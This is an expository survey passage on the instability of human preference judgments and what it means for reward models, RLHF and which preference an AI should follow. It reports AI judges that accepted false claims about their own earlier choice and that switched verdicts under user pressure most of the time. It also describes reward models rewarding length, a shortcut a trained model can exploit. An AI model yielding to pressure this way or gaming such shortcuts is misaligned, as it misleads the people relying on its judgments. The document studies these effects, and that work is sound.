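*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better test, because the researchers planned their repeated questions in advance. Participants imagined that two patients needed a transplant and there was only one kidney available. They compared the patients on eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and alcohol consumption before diagnosis. Boerstler and colleagues had used a similar design in 2024, but with fewer than 50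 people.

Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were up to three days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients randomly placed on the left or right to make the repeats harder to recognise. Someone who completed three to five sessions therefore answered each of these six comparisons six to ten times.

On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated question differed from the answer that person gave most often. Response instability, which measures how often two of a person's answers to the same question differ, would be higher. It would be about 11% if 6% of the person's answers differ from the usual one, and about 32% if 20% do. Jenke and King found 23% for choices between invented political candidates, which is within that range.

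Even the 20% is more serious than it sounds, because a person's most common answer always makes up at least half of their answers. Someone who answered by flipping a coin six times would depart from their most common answer only 34% of the time on average. So on the questions they answered least consistently, participants were more than halfway to answering at random.

People's answers were steadier when fewer considerations conflicted. In the two easiest questions, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and people rarely changed their answers. They changed them much more often when two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal, or when the features split four against four. People who used more features in their decisions also changed their answers more often, as did those who took longer to decide. In Jenke and King's surveys, by contrast, the hurried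 answers were the unstable ones, so people here may have paused longer when they found a question hard.

Keswani and colleagues then looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and checked how often a person's models from different sessions predicted the same choice of patient. They split participants at the median on this measure and on how steady their answers were, which produced four types.

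| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the most important one over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and their importance kept shifting |

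People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired. Keswani and colleagues stress that we can't tell which from their choices alone. The difference matters when deciding which of two conflicting answers an AI system should follow.

The four types may also be less distinct than they look. A median split labels half the participants unstable, however stable they all are. Sixty answers are few for estimating the importance of eight features, so a person who answers somewhat randomly will produce a different model in each session even if her values never change. The two measures correlated at 0.65, perhaps because the same noise affected both.

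Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained three kinds of AI model on the answers, two separately for each person and one on everyone's answers together. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable type than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't reliably repeat. But for the least stable type, models trained on one session also usually made more errors on later sessions the further away those sessions were, as would happen if the way people decide were really changing.

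These results exclude most of the study's participants. Of the 1,410 who started, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The people who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left, so the true instability may be higher. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices over two weeks at most. The choices of doctors who allocate real organs might be more stable, and anyone's choices might change more over several years.

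### What annotators miss when someone swaps their choice

Wu tested annotators by adapting the experiments in which people defended photographs they had rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of their choices, the page where they explained their choice showed the rejected response under the words "You selected this response as the better one". Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, missing 91%, and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

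But they did not all adopt the wrong response as their own. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the response the person had actually chosen, although a different one was on the screen. Another 21.0% matched the swapped response, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. When Wu asked afterwards, some people who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick, so they may have noticed and not bothered to complain.

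Wu goes too far in concluding that the result undermines RLHF's assumption that preferences are stable. Participants had already made their real choice by clicking on a response before the swap, and that click is what a developer would record. Ordinary annotation involves no swap, and Wu left asking people to judge the same pair again for future work.

The experiment is better evidence that annotators won't catch mistakes in their own data. Wu describes one such mistake, a bug that went unnoticed for months in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Written explanations wouldn't reliably expose such mistakes either, since a fifth of them praised a response the writer had rejected.

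### Are AI judges steadier?

Wu also gave fifteen AI models a version of the same test. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake, going along with it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six went along with it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

The models could easily correct the mistake because their original choices and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went along with the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also got significantly worse, but six models still caught nearly every mistake.

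The models changed their choices far more often under pressure. When Wu stated a model's choice correctly but told it that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. This matters if someone can argue with the judge, but nobody does in most automated grading. Most of the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were well behind the best available in late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

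As with the human annotators, this test doesn't measure whether an AI judge would give the same verdict if asked again. Other studies suggest it usually would. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an AI judge graded the same replies twice, and its two grades agreed on 88% to 90% of them. *TaP* (2025) reports that different AI annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on 300 comparisons, well above the rate for human annotators.

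Consistent judgments can still depend on the order in which the responses appear. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), AI judges standing in for users with particular tastes repeated their verdicts consistently, but between 16.5% and 36.3% of their judgments depended on which response came first. For one user, rewording the description given to the judge raised the share of order-dependent judgments from 49.4% to 73.4%. A judge that always favours the first response will pass any retest that keeps the order the same, so its verdicts are reliable in the technical sense but poor evidence of which response is better.

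### Where judgments hold steady

People seem steadiest about AI when they describe in general terms what they want from it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years, during which the share using AI every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. In 2023 each had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. When they saw these again, 92.0% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, and most of the edits were small.

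This result is encouraging, but the test was not strict. People tend to agree with a statement in front of them, especially one they know they wrote. Asking them to write a new one from scratch would have been a harder test.

Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. Participants talked to four models, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The rankings and ratings produced the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, though participants gave both at the end of the same conversations. Chance would give 25%. Two of the models were almost equally popular, so many of the mismatches may be near-ties, where a change of favourite matters little to the user. Participants' behaviour was an even weaker guide to their favourite. The model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, was the favourite they named only 30% to 39% of the time.

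Stable general preferences may also not predict particular choices well. Before their first conversations in 2023, PRISM participants rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one response over another. The researchers suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation.

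A much smaller study, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), found a similar contrast in expert work. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task months later. In all three myths, the expert placed the boundaries in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. One reader is weak evidence, but noticing that a story has changed direction plausibly takes less interpretation than deciding what the change means.

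Across these studies, judgments were most stable when the considerations all favored the same option or the annotator had clear criteria to apply. They were least stable when people had to weigh one good thing against another, or when the options were close. Developers may be collecting more of these difficult judgments as models improve, because it is harder to compare two good responses than a good one and a bad one.

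## What does a model learn from unstable answers?

Unstable answers do little harm to a reward model if the errors in them are random. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, but that each annotator gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e. A vote for A can come from someone who prefers A and answers correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slips. If p is the share of annotators who prefer A, the expected share of votes for A is

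(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If e is 0.2, A gets 65% of the votes instead of 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns votes into scores, the gap between the responses shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. A is still ahead, as it would be for any e below one half.

More labels make up for the lost strength. The majority of 11 labels favours A about 97% of the time when nobody slips and about 85% when e is 0.2. A developer would need roughly three times as many of the noisier labels to get back to 97%.

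Converse's coin-flippers fit the same formula. A coin flip picks the wrong side half the time, so an annotator who flips a coin on 40% of comparisons has an e of 0.2. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models inattentive annotators this way, with the same chance of a random label whatever the responses contain. Even if 70% of all answers were coin flips, A would still get 57.5% of the votes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test of random noise in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions. The results still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely, perhaps because the noise needed more comparisons to average out.

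The strength of a preference is harder to recover than its direction. A 65% vote for A could mean that 75% of people prefer A but everyone chooses the option they don't prefer a fifth of the time, or that 65% prefer A and no one makes mistakes. Asking the same people again would tell these two cases apart, just as it would tell disagreement from wavering.

### When errors follow a cue

As in a survey, people without preferences can reverse the result if most of them pick the same option. Suppose 100 people compare two responses, A and B. Only 30 have settled views, and 20 of them prefer A while 10 prefer B. The other 70 have no preference, but 60% of them pick B because it is longer. B wins by 52 votes to 48, and 42 of its votes come from people with no preference.

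Recruiting more people makes this worse. If a developer drew panels at random from a large population like this one, B would win about 62% of panels of 100, 89% of panels of 1,000 and almost every panel of 10,000. Even a modest lean towards length is enough, since B wins once more than 57% of the people without a preference choose it.

A reward model trained on such votes will learn the cue along with the preference. Suppose the training data also include pairs in which most settled raters favour the longer response. The same 100 people would choose that response by 62 to 38. If the model gives each response one number for whatever the settled raters like and another for length, the values that fit both results are about 0.20 and 0.28. If it had been trained on the settled raters alone, it would have learned 0.69 and zero. An algorithm that later adjusts a language model to get high scores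 can therefore raise the score more by making responses longer than by improving them.

Pooling answers removes errors that are independent of what the responses contain, but not errors that follow a cue such as a response's position or length. Developers can sometimes fix this by randomising the cue. If each response appears on the left half of the time, a habit of clicking on the left becomes random error and cancels out. Length is harder to randomise because it is part of the response.

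*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random labelling errors with errors that consistently favoured shorter responses. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the errors favouring shorter responses affected 20% or more of the labels, a version of DPO designed to model noise did worse than ordinary DPO. Performance declined more gradually with the paper's own method, which gives fragile comparisons less weight and doesn't try to model the noise. In simulations for *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), more comparisons reduced random error but did not remove the effect of a fixed error in how the learner represented the situation.

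### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how much random error real reward models can tolerate by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version of the data and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at a swap rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, fell by just 0.9 percentage points at a swap rate of 10% and 4.5 points at 30%. It reached chance only at 50%.

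This is roughly what the formula predicts, since random flips shrink the gaps without reversing them. For a pair that splits annotators 75 to 25, the gap should halve at a flip rate of about 23%, and for a 90 to 10 split, at about 19%. The smaller model lost strength slightly faster than that, and the larger one more slowly. A halved gap matters little in itself, because a developer can double every score.

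Changes in the ranking matter more than changes in accuracy. Models trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from models trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, they ranked 20% differently. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because corrected errors largely offset new ones. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

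The original labels already contained errors before any were swapped. Anthropic's researchers and the annotators agreed on only 63% of the labels. If both groups had the same true preferences and made mistakes equally often, each would have to be wrong about 24% of the time to agree that rarely. Wu assumes a lower error rate of 10% to 15%.

Wu also checked whether the damaged reward models could still pick good responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selections. The improvement over a random pick was 0.335 points for models trained on the original labels and fell to about zero at a swap rate of 50%. The result at 50% was unavoidable because those labels contain no information. The scores would also reflect any bias in the original labels. As the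 number of responses grew, every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores. This was bound to happen because the best of 64 scores is rarely lower than the best of four. A developer who looked only at those scores could therefore think the picks were improving when they were not.

With half the labels swapped, the scores still tended to rise with length (rank correlation 0.39). Labels swapped at that rate carry no information about length, so this tendency must have come from the model or its training. Errors in the labels can weaken the real signal and make the scores depend more on a shortcut that did not come from the annotators.

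In a further test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels but chose which ones. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because confusing two nearly equal responses should do less harm than confusing a good one with a bad one. Wu's explanation is that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. The result could be worrying because people waver most on close pairs, as the kidney study found, though a wavering annotator would reverse only about half of those labels and Wu reversed all of them. The test is therefore a better guide to what happens when annotators decide close cases by a shared cue.

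### What a single score hides

Annotators' answers can also depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering, what they have in mind or which instructions they are following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They proved that if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the standard method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of votes it gets against the others.

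Suppose that 60 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B has the highest average win rate and gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that B beats A about 58% of the time, but A won 60% of those comparisons. If the developer had never generated C, A would have scored highest.

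B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But the developer probably never decided to use this rule, and annotators could exploit it. If the 60 who prefer A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The table could also describe one woman who compares the responses on many occasions. On 60% of them she thinks mainly of accuracy and ranks the responses A, B, C. On the rest she thinks of kindness and ranks them B, C, A. The reward model would give B the highest score even though she usually prefers A.

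Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and 10 to the other 20%. Including it is then worth 1.2 per user on average, but 80% of users would choose an answer without it. If it were worth only 2 to the low-income students, the average would be −0.4 and everyone would make the same choices. No learner given only these choices can tell the two cases apart, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons would not solve the problem.

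They also identify a harmless case, in which the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to the value of every response. The order of the scores then matches the order of the average values. Ordinary wavering may come close to this, but a cue such as length does not, because it raises the apparent value of only some responses.

Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each response, which can show where hidden context matters. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harm. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated ranges and scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy in judging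 helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. Using the low end works well when a low score from one point of view is a good reason for caution. But the method doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's wavering, and either could produce a wide range.

### Wants or mistakes?

So far the examples have assumed that somebody knows which answers are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could work that out from behaviour. They imagine a learner that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. It has to explain this behaviour, π, by finding what the person wants, R, and the process that turns those wants into actions, p, including any biases:

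p(R) = π

Any reward function R will fit a person's choices if the learner can choose a suitable p, the model of how that person turns preferences into choices. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer response may prefer length, or may prefer accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long responses | She picks what she wants |
| Accurate responses | She mistakes length for accuracy |
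| Short responses | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer response out of habit |

Each explanation predicts all her choices perfectly, so observing more of her choices can't show which explanation is correct. An AI system that acted on the wrong one could give her the opposite of what she wants.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help identify what a person wants. The explanation that she wants the reverse of everything and always acts against her wants takes hardly more information to describe than the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. The explanation that she wants whatever she happens to do is probably simpler than the truth, because it doesn't have to specify any human biases. They argue this last point informally rather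 than proving it, but the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what she wants.

People nevertheless often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that no amount of observation can supply them. The framing experiments also rely on one, because changing your choice when "200 people will be saved" is reworded as "400 people will die" is inconsistent only if you care about the outcome and not how it is described.

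*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a narrower version of the problem in conversations with AI systems. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another whose rewards are scaled differently.

### How much does a learner have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few assumptions about wants and biases could make it possible to infer the rest from data, and they do not conclude that the task is hopeless. Their result would still be bad news if those assumptions had to be exactly right, since nobody has a perfect theory of human error.

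Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how close to right they must be. They first proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred wants. To get this result, though, they had to make the person behave oddly in precisely the situations that the learner had observed. Under a milder condition they proved a much more encouraging result:

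expected squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

Here c reflects how sharply the likelihood of someone's choices depends on what they want. A better model of human error therefore lowers the upper bound on the learner's error. The condition roughly means that a person's choices respond consistently to their wants. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more should never make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but many familiar biases satisfied it in their experiments, which included people playing the game Lunar Lander.

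Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the right model of the person could find a unique answer, and they measure how much the learner loses when that model is slightly wrong. Because of that assumption, their theorem doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. It also gives little assurance when a learner mistakes a reversed annotator for a sensible one, because that error is not small.

Assuming the wrong type of error can also lead a learner to misjudge what people want. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), learners given the correct type of bias did reasonably well, and some biases made people's preferences easier to infer. Learners that always assumed random error did far worse. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes random error infers that the nearby reward is almost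 as good as the larger one.

People who are still finding out what they like pose a related problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they do as well as the best option. Without further assumptions, a model can learn which option that person likes best in each situation, but not how the others compare. If the person also makes worse mistakes less often, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, the model can use the pattern of mistakes to estimate the rest.

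### Correcting the labels

The simplest corrections reverse the formula for random errors. If a developer knows that e is 0.2 and sees 65% of the votes go to A, the true share is (0.65 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4), or 75%. A method called Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, does the same thing during training. It replaces the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, the loss, with

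[(1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on the correct labels when averaged over random flips. When e is one half, the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero. Most real error rates are between 5% and 20%, according to the guide, which is close to how often people departed from their usual choice in the kidney study. But the correction is sensitive to the estimate of e. A developer who assumed an e of 0.3 in the example would conclude that 87.5% of people prefer A.

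A single error rate for every comparison is also implausible. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each pair from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model's scores for them are. Pairs with a rate near one half then have almost no influence on training, and the method can reverse labels that are probably wrong according to its estimates. It assumes that people's underlying preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that errors have external causes, such as distraction. It uses the size of the difference in length but not which response is longer, so it can represent annotators who make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not the 70 people in the earlier example who lean towards the longer response.

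Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the gap between two options' scores by a number β for each annotator. An annotator with a β of 1 follows the standard formula, one with a β of 0 clicks at random, and one with a β of −1 systematically chooses the worse option. The method learns the scores and the βs together from the comparisons.

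On about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, this raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed careless workers. The benefit was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers. Methods that estimate competence then lost little accuracy, while simpler ones became much less accurate.

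The formula gives the same probabilities if every score and every β changes sign, so the workers' answers can't rule out the reversed explanation. To rule it out, a developer has to assume that most workers are trying to answer correctly. That assumption is easy to accept for ages, which have a right answer. With preferences, however, a worker who sincerely likes what most others dislike will get a negative β, and the method will count her votes as evidence for the majority's view.

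*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method estimates how often each annotator would choose A, choose B or declare a tie if the true answer were A, B or a tie. It uses these estimates to guess the true answers, then uses the guesses to improve the estimates, and repeats. It drops apparent ties from training and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. In a dataset with 227 annotators, it labelled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. One model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated test, rose from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%. Removing the comparisons that annotators had felt least confident about achieved about half of that gain. Another model's score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

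Dropping comparisons without a clear winner is a sensible response to annotators who have no preference. But Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has one true answer, and they judge annotators' reliability by how well their answers fit the pattern of everyone's answers. If many annotators favour longer responses, they will agree with one another and may look reliable. The method also can't judge people who have labelled only a few pairs, and it gave some of them very low scores for that reason.

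Removing inconsistent annotators can change majority verdicts, as it did in Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of harm ratings, where the more consistent annotators were also stricter. The kidney study found that inconsistent people are still not easy to predict when their answers are kept in the data.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of bias in individual comparisons. Where it finds them, the reward model treats the annotator's choice as less rational and learns less from it. This improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism, because the system can overrule what people explicitly said. For example, it could give little weight to the choices of an annotator who really does enjoy long, flattering replies.

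## Which preference should an AI follow when people change their answers?

Suppose a woman takes part in a study like the kidney one. On Monday she gives the only kidney to patient A, who has two young children. On Friday she sees the same pair again and gives it to patient B, who has no children but would live several years longer with the transplant. A developer who wants a system to choose as she would want it to has to decide whether it should pick A or B.

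If she answered fifty more times, the developer might learn that she picks A on 60% of occasions, or that she picks B mostly when she is tired. But even a perfect record of her answers in every situation would not show the developer which situation should count. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) make this point in *Beyond Revealed Preference* about a person who wants one thing when choosing in advance and another when the moment arrives. Some people would trust the advance choice because it is made away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because the person properly appreciates what is on offer only at that moment.

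Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes in people's answers that come from learning or reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. That seems sensible, but people's choices alone rarely show which kind of change occurred. The proposals below differ mainly in what a developer would have to find out instead.

### The latest answer

The simplest rule is to follow a person's latest answer. People learn, and someone who has changed her mind usually expects others to act on what she thinks now.

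Following her later answer works well if she learned something during the week, such as how much longer patient B was likely to live. But if she was only wavering, as most people who changed their answers in Kiley and Vaisey's surveys seem to have been, the AI has no more reason to follow her Friday answer than her Monday one.

If an AI followed only a person's latest answer, what it did for them would also depend on the time of day it asked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. This was true whatever the time of delivery.

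People sometimes ask others to disregard what they will say later. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction could not honor her first request, but she could never change her mind if it always enforced that request. To decide which instruction to follow, the assistant would need to know why she changed it and whether she still thinks her earlier self had the right to bind her.

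### The answer she would give on reflection

Another proposal is to follow what the woman would say if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through, rather than what she said on either day. Philosophers call such accounts full-information theories. Richard Brandt wrote in 1959 of judges who were "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI and called it coherent extrapolated volition. He proposed that an AI system should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

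Following the preferences people would have if they were better informed is attractive because people often want things by mistake. Someone with a nut allergy might order a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, and a good waiter would warn her. Economists have a version of this idea. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein judge people's decisions against the ones they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to reconstruct those decisions "preference purification".

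Purification works when everyone can agree on what the mistake was. Every student who saw the gambles already added together picked the better combination, and Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for the same energy has probably made a mistake. With other inconsistencies, the mistake is harder to identify. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it is hard to say whether the first group valued the mug too highly or the second group didn't value it enough.

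Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser whose preferences are distorted by psychological faults. They see no psychological evidence that people contain one. To show that removing the faults might not reveal consistent preferences, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't lead him to rank one above the other, he may still feel like taking whichever is more prominent, and doing so would not be a reasoning error.

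The same could be true of the choice about who gets the kidney. Even if the woman knew every medical fact about both patients, her beliefs might not determine how many years of life outweigh two children's need for a parent.

Reflection can also lead to more than one answer. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of rational choice, once noticed that his own preferences violated his theory. He preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. To see what was wrong, he rewrote the gambles as prizes on 100 lottery tickets.

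| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so on his theory they should not affect the choice. On the other 11 tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. To be consistent, he had to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Savage decided that he wouldn't swap a sure $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, so he changed his second choice from gamble 4 to gamble 3. But someone who felt surer about gamble 4 could have changed the first choice from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead and been equally consistent. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's reasoning led to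 the only correct answer.

Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification needs no inner agent if the relevant standard is structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how she reasons). This may answer the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help much with Savage's problem, because two different sets of preferences can each fit together perfectly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who also defends purification, accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options.

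Reflection can still be useful despite this objection. If the woman changed her answer because she misread a number, reflection would probably correct it. But a developer would need to know what she would say under conditions that nobody can fully create, and whether she would say the same thing if she had started from a different thought. If her answer would change, Infante and colleagues suggest describing the developer's work more modestly. A doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient might adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers until they fit a workable model. That can be reasonable, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

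### Only what she chooses every time

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not affect which option is better for the person. These include the time of the choice, how someone presents the options, and an irrelevant number. Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

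If the day of the week is an ancillary condition, this rule ranks neither patient above the other. But if there were a patient C, and the woman never chose C when A or B was available, the rule would rank both A and B above C.

The rule can handle circular choices, which no set of reward-model scores can reproduce. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she then has to choose from all three, she must pick one, say A. She has now chosen A while C was available, so the rule no longer ranks C above A. The other two rankings still hold, but they don't form a circle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never produces a circle, however many options there are, as long as the person would choose something from every finite set.

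The rule also gives sensible answers when an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, as in the experiment with social security numbers. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. She would buy it for $10 and refuse it at $60 whichever number she saw, so a learner could act on both choices. Between $16 and $56, the rule doesn't determine whether she prefers to buy it. That range narrows as the number affects her less, until the rule gives the same answers as ordinary economics.

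The rule may leave too few preferences for an AI to follow. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful", and random variation in people's answers makes the problem worse. Someone who picks her favourite 87% of the time has about a 25% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row and a 6% chance of doing so twenty times. A learner that applied the rule to raw answers would therefore find fewer preferences the more often it repeated its questions, even if those preferences were as strong as hers. It would first have to average out the random variation, then apply the rule only to the differences that remained.

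Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard some choices, such as those made when a person could not pay attention or process the information. If the woman was exhausted on Friday, the developer could drop Friday's answer and give the kidney to A. But someone has to decide what counts as exhaustion, and Bernheim and Rangel also leave it to the analyst to decide which conditions are ancillary. They point out that if every detail of a situation counted as part of the option, no two choices would ever conflict, because nobody would ever face the same option twice.

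Even then, the hospital has to decide which of the two patients gets the kidney. An economist comparing policies can report that the evidence is ambiguous, but a system that has to act needs some other way to choose.

### Norms for the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences can change, conflict or be missing, and some are ones that nobody should help satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role.

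Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do this without describing it that way. An annotator who marks one response as more helpful or less harmful is usually judging how well the response meets a standard, not reporting what she would like for herself, so her choice is evidence about that standard. They see little harm in learning a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, since people are usually willing to trade off price against quality.

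One suggestion for a general AI assistant is to ask what a good human assistant would do. The AI would then not assume that it knew what someone wanted, or that a preference from one setting applied in another. When someone faced a hard choice, it would help them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best. It would also refuse to help them harm other people.

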